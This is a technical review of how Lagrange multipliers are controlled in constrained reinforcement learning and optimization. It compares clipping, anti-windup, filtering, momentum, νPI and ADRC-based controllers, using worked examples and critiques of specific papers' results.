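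A separate cap on the integral solves this. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026), a paper on controlling underwater vehicles, gives 50% to 80% of the output range as a typical cap. If λ is capped at 5, the integral's cap would be 2.5 to 4, which leaves room for the proportional and derivative terms. But when cost has settled at its limit, the integral has to supply all of λ*, so its cap must also be above λ*. The cap on λ would then have to be at least 1.25 times λ* if the integral is capped at 80% of the range, or twice λ* if it is capped at 50%.

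Another option is to pause integration while the output is at its cap and the violation would push it higher. The integral then needs no separate cap, but a large proportional term may pause integration too early. With K_P = 0.2 and a cap of 5, the proportional term alone exceeds the cap for any violation above 25, and the integral can't adjust toward λ* until the violation shrinks.

Back-calculation adjusts the integral according to how much the limits have changed the output. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, use a version of it for inequality constraints, with two equations:

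λ = max(0, ξ + K_P v)

dξ/dt = k (λ − ξ)

Here v is the violation, ξ is the stored integral and k is a rate. While λ is above zero, λ − ξ equals K_P v, so ξ integrates the violation with gain k K_P. When the floor holds λ at zero, ξ decays at a rate proportional to its size and never becomes negative. This decay is slower than under ordinary integration, so the controller retains more of its estimate of λ* during a safe period.

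Centorrino and colleagues apply this rule only at the floor, but it also works with an upper cap. In the windup example with k = 0.1, K_P = 0.1 and a cap of 5, ξ approaches 5 without passing it, and λ returns to zero 10 iterations after the cost does. With the same gains and a cap on the output alone, λ would take 150 iterations. However, one rate now controls both normal integration and recovery, and the rule requires a proportional term. The paper proves convergence for several classes of convex problems and tests the method on optimization and control problems, but not on reinforcement learning.

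### Little evidence from ablations

Experiments that isolate the effect of clipping or anti-windup in safe reinforcement learning appear to be rare. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) reports one, using a PPO variant that caps λ at 50 and pauses the integral at either end of the range. Hou and colleagues removed this protection in three tasks, with five seeds and 500,000 steps per run, and measured each policy's highest average cost per step in 20 test episodes. The mean of this worst-case cost rose in all three tasks, with the largest increase in a Button task, from 0.414 to 0.668, where the limit on average cost was 0.65. Results from individual seeds overlapped, so they do not claim statistical significance.

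The direction of the effect suggests that the pause at zero mattered more than the cap. An integral that is too high prolongs the penalty, which should lower cost, while a very negative integral delays the penalty and raises cost. This controller has no floor on the integral, and its final policies in the main experiments stayed well below the cost limit in the navigation tasks, so removing the pause would have let the integral become very negative. The PID method of Stooke and colleagues already prevents this by keeping the integral at or above zero.

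The controller also adds all three terms to the previous λ, like the rule in the comment in OmniSafe's code, so its integral term, already a running total, is summed again at each update. Windup may do more damage in such a controller, so anti-windup may help less in an ordinary one.

### Forgetting old violations

A leaky integral loses a fixed share of its value in every iteration. With a 5% leak per iteration in the windup example, λ rises to 17.4 instead of 40 and returns to zero in 30 iterations. Like the quadratic term of Ding and colleagues, the leak adds damping but leaves the cost above the limit. In this example, the excess is 5 if λ* = 1.

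An averaged integral works in the same way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, adopted one for their algorithm CDMPO because the ordinary integral grows quickly when the limit is tight and the initial policy unsafe. Their update is

I ← I + w (Δ − I)

where Δ is the current violation and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Under a constant violation, I approaches Δ and stops growing. With w = 0.05 and K_I = 0.2, this is the leaky integral of the example. At rest I equals Δ, so the violation that remains is λ*/(K_P + K_I).

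On the Goal task with a car and a limit of 25, CDMPO with the averaged integral met the limit and had a good return. Ordinary PID control often broke the limit and had an erratic return, while proportional control alone had a low return. The paper attributes the low return to a steady-state error, an offset that never disappears. But the averaged integral also has such an offset, so this cannot fully explain the difference. The paper shows these results only as curves. Its pseudocode also differs from its equation by adding only the positive part of Δ − I, so an integral implemented from the pseudocode would never fall.

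*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) proposed dual restarts for training sparse neural networks. A dual restart resets λ to zero whenever the constraint holds, which is the multiplier's best response to a safe policy. In the windup example, λ would drop from 40 to zero in a single iteration.

However, if the solution requires a positive λ, a restart erases it. In the undamped running example, cost returns to 25 at iteration 16, when λ is 2. Resetting λ to zero recreates the starting state, so cost climbs to 35 again, and the cycle repeats every 16 iterations. Cost never falls below the limit and averages about 31. The restarts therefore remove over-conservatism but double the rate at which violations add up.

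Noise may also trigger restarts by mistake. If the true cost is 30 and estimates are typically off by 5, about one estimate in six falls below 25 and removes the penalty while the policy is still unsafe. Sohrabi and colleagues consider restarts unsuitable for constrained problems in general, because restarting requires determining exactly whether the constraint holds.

### Limiting the change per step

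Limiting how much λ may change per iteration can remove the asymmetry behind windup. If the limit is K_I times d, λ rises no faster than it can fall. In the windup example this limit is 0.25, so λ rises to 10 and then takes 40 iterations to return to zero. The limit also blocks sudden jumps from the derivative term. But a limit that is too tight slows the response to ordinary violations. In the undamped running example, a limit of 0.1 per iteration makes the cost swing between 12.5 and 37.5 instead of between 15 and 35.

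The table compares the remedies that work without a proportional term.

| Remedy | Highest λ | Iterations until λ is zero again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 |
| Cap of 5 on the output only | 5 | 160 |
| Cap of 5 on the integral | 5 | 20 |
| Integration paused at λ = 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Leak of 5% per iteration | 17.4 | 30 |
| Dual restart | 40 | 1 |
| Change of at most 0.25 per iteration | 10 | 40 |

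Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, limits the steps indirectly by dividing each one by the recent size of the gradient. Under a constant violation, λ then moves by about the step size each iteration, however large the violation is. SafePO, a separate library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses Adam for its multiplier, with a step size of 0.035. In the windup example, λ would then be only about 1.4 after 40 iterations. But the earlier, larger violations would still shrink Adam's steps while λ was falling, so λ would need well over 100 iterations to return to zero.

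### Softplus and logarithmic forms

Some programs store another variable, ν, and calculate λ from it, which keeps λ positive without a floor. The softplus form is λ = log(1 + e^ν). A small gradient step on ν changes λ by the dual ascent step times (1 − e^(−λ))². At λ = 5 this factor is 0.99, so softplus does almost nothing to limit windup. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.009, so a penalty that starts near zero grows about a hundred times more slowly than under dual ascent.

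In the logarithmic form, λ = e^ν and the program adds K_I times the violation to ν, so each update multiplies λ by a factor, as in some controllers for language models. In the windup example, λ would grow by a factor of e^40 and take the same 160 iterations to return to its starting value, so this form needs a cap even more than dual ascent does. With a cap of 5, λ falls from 5 to 1 in 7 iterations, compared with 16 for dual ascent.

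The logarithmic form also needs a lower limit above zero, because λ may become tiny during a long safe period. Under a constant violation of 10, the logarithmic form takes about 70 iterations to raise λ from 0.001 to 1, whereas dual ascent takes 10.

Neither form adds damping. Suppose λ changes at a rate of f(λ) times the violation v, where f is any positive function. The undamped running example then conserves the quantity

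v²/2 + 2 ∫ (λ − 1)/f(λ) dλ

so the shape of the cycle depends on f, but its size stays the same from one cycle to the next.

### What OmniSafe clips and smooths

OmniSafe has one class for the plain multiplier and another for the PID version, and they treat limits differently.

| | Plain class | PID class |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on λ | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit on λ | None unless the user sets one | `penalty_max`, but only if `sum_norm` and `diff_norm` are both off |
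| Upper limit on the integral | Same as for λ | 1 if `diff_norm` is on, otherwise none |
| Smoothing | None | Proportional and derivative terms, but not the integral |

In the plain class, the multiplier's upper bound is the only setting with a default value, and that default is no bound. The list of multiplier settings in OmniSafe's tutorial doesn't include the upper bound, so a user who relies on the tutorial may not know that one can be set.

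OmniSafe's PID class has no default settings, so the calling program must supply them all. If `diff_norm` is on, the class limits both λ and the integral to 1. If only `sum_norm` is on, it ignores `penalty_max` and λ has no upper limit. If both are off, it caps the output but lets the integral keep growing. This combination takes 160 iterations to recover in the windup example. One extra line that also limits the integral to `penalty_max` fixes this.

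Spoor and colleagues list a maximum penalty of 100 for their PID runs, but the multiplier λ probably never reached this cap. They used K_I = 0.0001 and started λ at 1, so it could have reached 100 only if cost had averaged more than 500 above the limit throughout training.

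## Filtering noise, and why momentum makes oscillation worse

The proportional term damps the swings in cost, but it also passes every error in the cost estimate on to λ. Averaging the estimates reduces these errors, but it makes the controller respond to older data, and this delay weakens the damping.

### The price of a smoother estimate

The usual filter is an exponential moving average, which mixes each new violation v into a stored average ξ:

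ξₜ = ν ξₜ₋₁ + (1 − ν) vₜ

The weight ν (unrelated to the stored variable in the softplus form) normally lies between 0 and 1, and a larger ν smooths more. A violation from j iterations ago has a weight of (1 − ν)νʲ. If the errors are independent, the sum of the squared weights gives the variance of the average relative to that of a single estimate:

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The data in ξ are on average ν/(1 − ν) iterations old, and ξ lags a steadily changing cost by the same number of iterations. At ν = 0.8, the typical error falls to a third, which would otherwise take nine times as many episodes per iteration, but the lag is 4 iterations.

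The table shows the running example with the filter applied to the proportional term but not to the integral. Here K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.02, and the estimates are typically off by 5.

| ν | Typical error after averaging | Lag in iterations | Size of each swing relative to the one a cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | no swings |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9 | 56% |
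| 0.95 | 0.8 | 19 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 99 | 99% |

With ν = 0.99 the proportional term hardly damps anything. But it never makes the swings grow, because only the damping arrives late.

Filtering the integral as well is riskier. In this example, each iteration of delay cancels about 0.04 of damping and K_P = 0.2 supplies 0.4, so the swings grow once the lag exceeds 10 iterations (ν > 0.91). Lags from successive filters also add up. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains a simulated car with a PID controller that averages the cost estimates and then averages the error again for the proportional term, so that term has both lags.

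Filtering removes less error than the error column shows if the program already averages over old episodes. In OmniSafe's tutorial setting, successive cost estimates share 30 of their 50 episodes, so their errors are similar and averaging the estimates cancels less of the error.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, measured this trade-off outside reinforcement learning. In one test, a linear program with 30 constraints, the algorithm estimated each constraint from four samples plus added noise. The filter reduced multiplier movement by 36%, but the share of late iterations with acceptably small violations fell from 100% to 54%. That share fell from 100% to 74% in a quadratic program and stayed at 100% in a mildly nonconvex one.

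Liu and colleagues attribute the extra violations to the slower response, but noise may also have helped the unfiltered method meet its limits. Their penalty cannot go below zero, so noise raises it on average, which creates an accidental safety margin. In a shorter run of the linear program with less noise, the unfiltered method kept violations acceptably small in only 61% of late iterations.

### The νPI update

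Sohrabi and colleagues built the filter into a controller that they call νPI (pronounced "nu PI"). It has no derivative term, and it filters only the proportional term:

λₜ₊₁ = λ₀ + K_P ξₜ + K_I (v₀ + v₁ + … + vₜ)

For an inequality constraint, a projection then sets negative results to zero. At ν = 0 this is an ordinary PI controller, and with K_P = K_I as well it is a one-sided optimistic update. Subtracting the formula for the previous iteration gives the recursive form:

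λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + K_I vₜ + K_P (ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁)

The recursive form adds only the *change* in the proportional term, so it avoids the mistake in OmniSafe's code comment, which adds the whole term each time.

The two forms agree only while λ stays above zero. Suppose λ is 0.5 and ν is 0, and cost drops from the limit to 10 below it, then returns. With the gains of the running example, both forms first set λ to zero. When cost is back at the limit, the direct form gives λ = 0.3. The recursive form gives λ = 2, because the projection removed most of the decrease but none of the later increase.

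Starting ξ at zero makes the first update to λ match gradient ascent. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend starting it at the first violation for this purpose, but by their formula that adds an extra K_P times the first violation to λ. A table in their appendix lists zero as the value used in practice.

### Three responses to a violation

Gradient ascent on λ (dual ascent) uses an update that depends only on the current violation. νPI also compares the current violation with the average of past violations. The next table shows how the two updates differ for K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and ν = 0, when the previous violation was 30.

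| New violation | Change in λ, gradient ascent | Change in λ, νPI | Response of νPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +0.45 | +0.75 | faster increase |
| 24 | +0.24 | +0.12 | slower increase |
| 12 | +0.12 | −0.24 | early decrease |
| −6 | −0.06 | −0.78 | faster decrease |

If the violation is growing, νPI raises λ faster than gradient ascent does. If it is shrinking slowly, νPI raises λ by less than gradient ascent does. If it has shrunk a lot, νPI lowers λ even though cost is still above the limit, because the current penalty is already reducing the violation. Sohrabi and colleagues group the last row with the first because νPI moves λ in the same direction as gradient ascent, but further, in both.

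The early decrease begins when the new violation falls below a fraction ψ of the past average, where

ψ = K_P (1 − ν) / (K_I + K_P (1 − ν))

With these gains, ψ is 2/3 at ν = 0, 1/2 at ν = 0.5 and 1/6 at ν = 0.9. A heavily filtered controller therefore keeps raising λ until the violation is almost gone, much as gradient ascent does.

### Momentum as a negative proportional gain

Applied to λ, Polyak momentum, the kind that Gidel and colleagues tested on GANs, gives the update

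λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + α vₜ + β (λₜ − λₜ₋₁)

A violation of 1 raises λ by α immediately, by αβ in the next iteration and by αβ² in the one after that. In total it raises λ by α/(1 − β). At any moment, λ therefore equals the result of gradient ascent with step size α/(1 − β), minus the increases still to come. These outstanding increases add up to αβ/(1 − β)² times the moving average ξₜ with ν = β. Polyak momentum is thus a special case of νPI:

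ν = β, K_I = α/(1 − β), K_P = −αβ/(1 − β)²

This is one half of a theorem by Sohrabi and colleagues. The other half covers Nesterov momentum, a variant with a look-ahead correction, for which K_P is −αβ²/(1 − β)². (To match the first step as well, ξ has to start at 1 − β times the first violation.)

With positive β, the proportional gain is negative, so the proportional term pushes λ in the wrong direction. As violations shrink, ξ falls and this term raises λ further. For example, α = 0.001 and β = 0.9 give K_I = 0.01 and K_P = −0.09. After a long violation of size 30 ends, plain gradient ascent stops raising λ, but momentum raises it by another 2.7. As a result, λ may keep rising even after cost has dropped below the limit.

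The effect on the undamped running example is large. In the next table, α varies to keep K_I at 0.02. The figures ignore the floor at λ = 0, which would eventually stop the growth.

| Update of λ | Implied K_P | Size of each swing relative to the one a cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Polyak, β = 0.9 | −0.18 | about 880% |
| Polyak, β = 0.5 | −0.02 | 177% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 100% |
| Polyak, β = −0.5 | +0.007 | 81% |
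| PI control | +0.2 | no swings |

Negative Polyak momentum gives a positive K_P, and Sohrabi and colleagues suggest that this is why Gidel and colleagues found it helpful in adversarial games. But its damping is weak, because K_P is always less than half of K_I for β between −1 and 0, whereas critical damping in the running example requires K_P to be ten times K_I. Negative Nesterov momentum doesn't help in this way, because its formula for K_P contains β², so K_P stays negative whatever the sign of β.

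### Momentum and Adam on an image classifier

Sohrabi and colleagues compared these updates on their sparsity task, which limits the connections in an image classifier, here a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Denser networks are more accurate, so the best solutions use all the connections allowed. With a limit of 30% across the whole network, gradient ascent ended 13.8 percentage points below the limit. Polyak and Nesterov momentum, with coefficients β from −0.9 to 0.9, ended between 13.4 and 17.2 points below it, and β = 0.9 was the worst setting for both. νPI with K_P = 14.4 ended 0.2 points below it.

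Negative momentum made almost no difference here, as expected from the formula for K_P. The step size for λ was 0.0008, so negative momentum could produce a K_P of at most 0.0002. In a separate test, even a K_P of 0.008 left the network 13.7 points below the limit.

Adam did better than momentum but was hard to tune. With a limit of 50%, the smallest of eight step sizes left the network 2 points above the limit, and the next one left it 7.3 points below. The four largest, from 0.001 to 0.08, came within 0.1 points, but training accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.5% over that range. νPI reached about 98% and ended within 0.2 points of the limit. With a limit of 30%, Adam never came closer than 0.7 points, and its largest step size ended 5.5 points below. The result thus moved back and forth as the step size grew, so the step size can't be tuned by the bisection that works for K_P. By default,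 Adam also averages the gradient with a coefficient of 0.9, which acts like positive momentum.

### The supervised-learning tests of νPI

In the layer-wise version of the sparsity task, each layer has its own limit and multiplier. The table shows where the lowest and highest layers ended relative to their limits, in percentage points averaged over five seeds, followed by test accuracy.

| Limit per layer | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with dual restarts | νPI |
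|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −27.8 to −5.2; 84.1% | 0 to 1.2; 85.3% | −1.7 to 0.1; 86.2% |
| 50% | −29.7 to −14.2; 77.5% | 0 to 1.0; 83.5% | −1.5 to 0.1; 83.6% |
| 30% | −24.8 to −17.0; 72.7% | 0 to 0.9; 82.9% | −0.3 to 0.3; 82.0% |
| 10% | −10.0 to −6.1; 49.6% | 0 to 1.6; 73.1% | −1.9 to 0.9; 42.8% |

The first row repeats the earlier result, which the paper's main text labels as a 30% limit. An appendix lists the same numbers under 70%, and the violations it reports as a share of the limit are consistent only with 70%.

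The same K_P worked for every layer of a network, while gradient ascent overcorrected by very different amounts from layer to layer. Dual restarts, which reset λ to zero once the constraint is satisfied, kept layers from ending well below the limit and were competitive on accuracy, but they left small violations. At the 10% limit, νPI had by far the lowest test accuracy of the three methods, although its training accuracy of 81.4% was close to the 83.1% with restarts.

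Only νPI ended with a useful multiplier value. In the version with one limit for the whole network, Sohrabi and colleagues reused the final λ from two νPI runs as a fixed penalty in new runs, which ended close to the intended density. Gradient ascent ended with λ at zero, and a new run with that penalty kept every connection.

The support vector machine (SVM) test shows the oscillation more directly. An SVM separates two classes with the widest possible gap, and every training example adds a constraint. The test used 70 examples from two species of iris, so there were 70 multipliers, whose correct values were known. Gradient ascent, both kinds of momentum and Adam failed to reach these values within 5,000 steps, even at their best settings. νPI reached them, provided K_P was at least about 1, and a larger K_P widened the range of K_I that worked. Filtering only made the results worse in this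 noise-free problem, and no tested combination of gains converged with ν = 0.9. Every method that didn't diverge classified all the examples correctly, so νPI's advantage was in the multipliers and constraints rather than accuracy.

Filtering did help in the fairness test. A network made yes-or-no predictions about people in census data, and the constraints required the same rate of positive predictions for ten groups defined by race and gender. Without a filter, νPI produced noisy multipliers and unstable training. With ν = 0.99, it reduced violations faster than gradient ascent and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89%. All the constrained runs, including those with gradient ascent, ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%, compared with 20% without constraints.

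In this test, Sohrabi and colleagues updated λ once per pass through the training data and measured the constraints on all of it. The noise must therefore have come from the network, which trained on small random batches between updates, and not from sampling the constraints. At ν = 0.99 the average is 99 passes old, which would remove nearly all the damping in the running example. But gradient ascent was already a strong baseline in this test, so there may have been little oscillation to damp.

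### Choosing the filter

Sohrabi and colleagues recommend ν = 0 when the constraint measurements are exact, which leaves only K_P and then K_I to tune. Liu and colleagues set their step sizes first and add a filter only if the constraint estimates are visibly noisy. In their energy-reserve task, the lightest filter they tried scored best and the heaviest scored worst, but the five configurations also differed in other settings.

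When episode costs are noisy, the period of the oscillation limits how large ν can be. The lag, ν/(1 − ν) iterations, should be well below a quarter of the period, because a correction that arrives a quarter of a cycle late no longer opposes the swing. In the running example, a quarter of the period is 8 iterations. A ν of 0.8 gives a lag of 4 iterations and removes two thirds of the noise. If λ is still too noisy, collecting more episodes per iteration is safer than raising ν because it adds no lag in iterations.

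### νPI in reinforcement learning

No published work appears to test νPI itself in reinforcement learning. In their 2025 overview of applications, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien cite νPI only for supervised learning, and cite Stooke and colleagues and Moskovitz and colleagues for reinforcement learning. In 2026, Liu and colleagues added a correction modelled on νPI to their own method, but they tested it on optimization and ranking problems. When they suddenly relaxed the constraints of a linear program, the correction left violations almost unchanged and made the multipliers move 20% more.

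The closest evidence comes from the Safety Gym experiments of Stooke and colleagues, who also smoothed the violation before applying K_P. With K_D at zero, their controller is nearly the same as νPI, except that its integral has a floor. Those experiments support using a filtered proportional term on robot tasks, but they don't compare different amounts of filtering. The three supervised tests can't show how much filtering reinforcement learning needs, because they measured their constraints exactly, whereas a reinforcement learning program has to estimate cost from a limited number of episodes.

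## Controllers that adapt to the task

Fixed gains suit one length of cost gradient. In the running example, its squared length is 2, and K_P = 0.2 prevents any swing. If the gradient doubles in length, a violation of 10 triggers a correction of 16, and cost lands 6 below the limit. If the gradient triples in length, the correction is 36, and the violations grow from one iteration to the next.

Zhang and colleagues used the same controller gains for the PID version of PPO on every benchmark task. On a Goal task with a simulated racing car, it exceeded the cost limit in 72% of training episodes, compared with 81% under dual ascent. On a box-pushing task with the same car, it exceeded the limit in 71% of episodes, compared with 58% under dual ascent. The rates varied by about 20 points between seeds, so neither difference is certain, but a controller that helps on one task may not help on another.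 Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore estimate or predict how cost responds to λ.

### A moving limit and an estimated disturbance

The method of Zhang and colleagues, ADRC-Lagrangian, comes from active disturbance rejection control. This branch of control engineering lumps everything the controller can't explain into one disturbance, estimates it and cancels it. For cost, the model is

d²J_C/dt² = f − λ

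where f is the disturbance and includes noise, the pull of the reward and the changing policy. (The paper's main text has a plus sign before λ, which would mean that the penalty raises cost. An appendix corrects it.) The model assumes that λ sets the acceleration of cost, whereas in Platt and Barr's equations it sets the speed.

The method replaces the limit d with a reference path r that starts at the initial cost and moves smoothly to d:

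r(t) = d + (a + (b + c_r a) t) e^(−c_r t)

Here a is the initial violation, b is the initial slope of cost and c_r sets the speed. For an initial cost of 125, a flat slope, a limit of 25 and c_r = 0.1, the path falls to 99 after 10 iterations, 66 after 20 and 34 after 40. In the windup example, where cost stays at 125 for 40 iterations, the integral then accumulates an error of about 2,100 instead of 4,000.

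The path allows some violation by design. In the running example, cost starts at the limit and is initially rising by 2 per iteration, so r = 25 + 2t e^(−c_r t). At c_r = 0.2, this is exactly how cost moves under critically damped PI control, with a peak of 28.7. At c_r = 0.1, the path peaks at 32.4. If training starts with a cost of 5, the path rises from 5 to 25, and the controller penalizes cost above the path even when that cost is below the limit.

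An observer, a small calculation that runs alongside training, estimates the disturbance from the slope of cost and the current λ. Its estimate f̂ follows

df̂/dt = ω_o (f − f̂)

so a larger observer gain ω_o tracks changes faster. With e = J_C − r as the distance from the path, the multiplier is

λ = k_ap e + k_ad de/dt + f̂ − d²r/dt²

Substituting this into the model gives

d²e/dt² + k_ad de/dt + k_ap e = f − f̂

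which is again a weight on a spring, with k_ap as the spring, k_ad as the friction and the estimation error as the only outside force.

### PID control with linked gains

The observer's equation can be integrated to express f̂ through e alone. The update then becomes

λ = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D de/dt − d²r/dt²

K_P = k_ap + ω_o k_ad, K_I = ω_o k_ap, K_D = k_ad + ω_o

With r fixed at d and ω_o constant, this is ordinary PID control, which Zhang and colleagues present as a special case of their method. A constant-gain observer therefore adds nothing beyond the three PID terms. They prove that the observer has a smaller estimation error than the integral term alone, but this doesn't establish an advantage over PID control with matching gains. The method differs from PID control only in the reference path and in changing ω_o during training.

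Anyone implementing the method should use the formulas above, because the published pseudocode sets K_D to ω_o + k_ap.

Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound for the gain ω_o from two sensitivities, L₁ and L₂, which limit how strongly f changes with cost and with the slope of cost. ω_o must exceed (L₁ − k_ap)/k_ad, L₂ − k_ad and the largest real root of a fourth-degree polynomial. The program estimates L₁ as the largest observed ratio of a change in the acceleration of cost to a change in cost. It estimates L₂ the same way, using the change in slope instead of the change in cost.

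Noisy costs make these ratios unreliable. When two cost estimates are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and a running maximum keeps any inflated ratio that results. Independent errors alone typically make the numerator about three times the denominator. With the default gains k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, even L₁ = 1 requires ω_o above 90. That corresponds to K_P = 1, K_I = 9 and K_D = 90, compared with 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 in the PID baseline.

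### The tuning that remains

The bound supplies ω_o, but the user still chooses k_ap, k_ad and c_r, even though the paper says that the bound removes trial-and-error tuning. In the paper's model, the default k_ap and k_ad provide very little damping, so an oscillation around the reference path would keep about 90% of its amplitude each cycle.

The choice of k_ap made a large difference. The table shows the share of PPO training episodes that broke the limit in single runs.

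| Controller | Car, Push task | Racing car, Goal task |
|---|---|---|
| ADRC, k_ap = 0.01 | 42.8% | 20.4% |
| ADRC, k_ap = 0.1 | 16.3% | 33.1% |
| ADRC, k_ap = 1 | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| PID | 67.3% | 79.3% |
| Dual ascent | 46.4% | 84.4% |

The best value differed between tasks, and on the Push task the largest value did worse than both baselines. As the speed c_r rose from 0.05 to 0.25 in equal steps, the rate on the Push task varied without a trend (44.7%, 16.3%, 56.7%, 12.3% and 34.0%). This irregularity suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the effect of c_r. Changing k_ad made almost no difference on that task.

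In a test on a simulated swimmer, the largest added noise raised the adaptive controller's violation rate from 11% to 24%, still below PID control's 35% without added noise. But the adaptive controller's average reward fell from 35.7 to 12.4, less than half the PID controller's 27.7.

### Results on OmniSafe

The main experiments used five seeds, a limit of 25 and four learning algorithms. PPO and its predecessor TRPO learn only from new episodes, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse stored experience. The table gives the percentage of training episodes that violated the limit, with standard deviations.

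| Task and algorithm | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, Goal, PPO | 80.9 ± 19.2 | 72.3 ± 25.0 | 47.1 ± 21.6 |
| Racing car, Goal, TRPO | 64.3 ± 23.4 | 49.3 ± 15.0 | 34.0 ± 8.1 |
| Racing car, Goal, DDPG | 71.4 ± 9.5 | 72.1 ± 4.1 | 68.4 ± 5.8 |
| Car, Goal, TRPO | 54.9 ± 6.7 | 44.8 ± 2.8 | 29.1 ± 3.7 |
| Car, Push, TRPO | 48.2 ± 6.2 | 40.1 ± 1.7 | 34.8 ± 8.4 |
| Car, Circle, DDPG | 51.9 ± 0.7 | 39.8 ± 4.3 | 51.5 ± 5.1 |

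The paper's main text lists 54.9, 44.8 and 29.1 under the Push task, but its appendix lists them under Goal. The appendix is probably right, since a separate PID run on Push had a rate of 38.4%. The DDPG results have the same mix-up. The main text reports a drop in mean violation from 7.3 to 2.9 on Push, but the appendix lists this drop under Goal, where 7.3 is the figure for dual ascent and 12.5 is the figure for PID. For Push, the appendix lists a drop from 8.2 to 7.1, but its rows for dual ascent and PID are identical, so one is probably a copy of the other.

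Across all 32 combinations of a car or racing-car task with an algorithm, the median reduction in violation rate relative to PID was 18%. The median was 34% for PPO and TRPO but 3% for DDPG and TD3. For a four-legged robot, violations were already rare under every controller in most settings.

Part of the reduction came from keeping cost further below the limit. On the car's Circle task with TRPO, average cost fell from 24.2 under PID to 16.2. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, it fell from 24.4 to 12.0, and average reward during training fell by 25%. The final hopping policy still earned more reward than the one trained with PID (1,384 compared with 1,038), so staying further below the limit reduced reward mainly during training.

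### Where the 74% comes from

The abstract reports that the method reduced violation rates by up to 74%, mean violations by 89% and average costs by 67%. All three figures match a comparison between one PPO run with k_ap = 0.01 and one PID run on the racing car's Goal task. With k_ap = 0.1, the reduction in the violation rate was 58%, and averaged over five seeds it was 35%. Another table lists the 74% run's numbers under TRPO on the car's Push task, where the reduction relative to PID would be 47%.

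The baselines differ between tables for a similar reason. The tuning and ablation tables give no spreads, and their rates are all multiples of 1/4,000, which fits single runs of 4,000 episodes. The adaptive controller's single run had a lower violation rate than its five-seed average in five of the six combinations that appear in both kinds of table, while PID's single run did so in only two. The five-seed averages are therefore a better guide to expected performance.

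### An ablation that changes more than one part

Zhang and colleagues removed the reference path and the adaptive ω_o one at a time. The table shows violation rates, again from single runs.

| Version | Car, Button, TRPO | Racing car, Goal, TRPO | Racing car, Goal, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 85.2% | 44.6% | 79.3% |
| Reference path with the PID gains | 71.9% | 40.5% | 65.4% |
| Constant limit with adaptive ω_o | 75.0% | 31.7% | 54.1% |
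| Full method | 26.4% | 29.1% | 33.1% |

The main text swaps the two middle labels for PPO. The second row adds only the path to the PID baseline, so it isolates the path's effect, which is a modest benefit. The third row is harder to interpret because its printed formula also drops ω_o from the proportional and derivative gains, weakening the controller in two ways.

The remaining improvement came with gains that were much larger and also changed, and no experiment tested PID control with constant gains of that size. The baseline may be too weak, because in the paper's model a PID controller settles only if K_P × K_D is greater than K_I, and for the baseline this product is 0.001 while K_I is 0.01. PID's lower violation rate with K_D = 1 on the car's Push task also suggests that the baseline is too weak.

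### Calculating λ from the expected response

If the controller knows how cost responds to λ, it can calculate the multiplier directly. One way is feedback linearization, which Stooke and colleagues suggested as future work. In Platt and Barr's equations, the violation v changes at the rate

dv/dt = −∇gᵀ∇f − λ|∇g|²

Choosing λ = (kv − ∇gᵀ∇f)/|∇g|² turns this into dv/dt = −kv, so the violation shrinks at a chosen rate k. In the running example, λ = 1 + kv/2, which includes the correct multiplier of 1 from the first iteration, before a total violation of 50 has accumulated. If ∇g doubles in length, the correction for a given violation shrinks to a quarter. However, any error in either gradient enters λ directly. *Constrained Optimization From a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) develops the approach for general optimization, not reinforcement learning, and includes a momentum-accelerated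 version for equality and inequality constraints.

*Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses model predictive control to choose the multiplier λ. At each update, the controller uses a model to predict cost several steps ahead under different sequences of multipliers. It picks the best sequence, applies its first value and then plans again from the new measurement. The paper's framework alternates between a module that sets the multiplier and one that trains the policy, and any feedback controller, including PID, can set the multiplier.

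A controller that predicts cost still has to be tuned, through the parameters of its model. Suppose a planner for the running example looks one step ahead and correctly models the change in cost as 2(1 − λ). It sets λ = 1 + v/2 and removes any violation v in one iteration. If the true response is twice as strong, a violation of 10 becomes −10, then 10 again, and the swings never shrink. If λ* rises to 1.5 but the planner still assumes it is 1, cost stays 1 above the limit. A practical planner has to keep correcting its estimates of both the response and λ*.

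### Penalties that begin below the limit

Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), the method of Yu and colleagues, has no running total. After each batch of episodes, it chooses the λ between zero and a cap that minimizes

τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

where R and C are the return and cost of one episode, c is the average cost, and τ and β are settings. Between the bounds, the solution satisfies

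λ = β (c + m − d)

Here m is a weighted average of the episodes' costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return, R − λC. At the default τ = 1, an episode whose penalized return is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight.

The program finds λ by ternary search, which needs no step size. Each round compares the objective at two points inside the interval and discards the outer third next to the worse point. Fifteen rounds narrow a range of 0 to 10 to a width of about 0.02.

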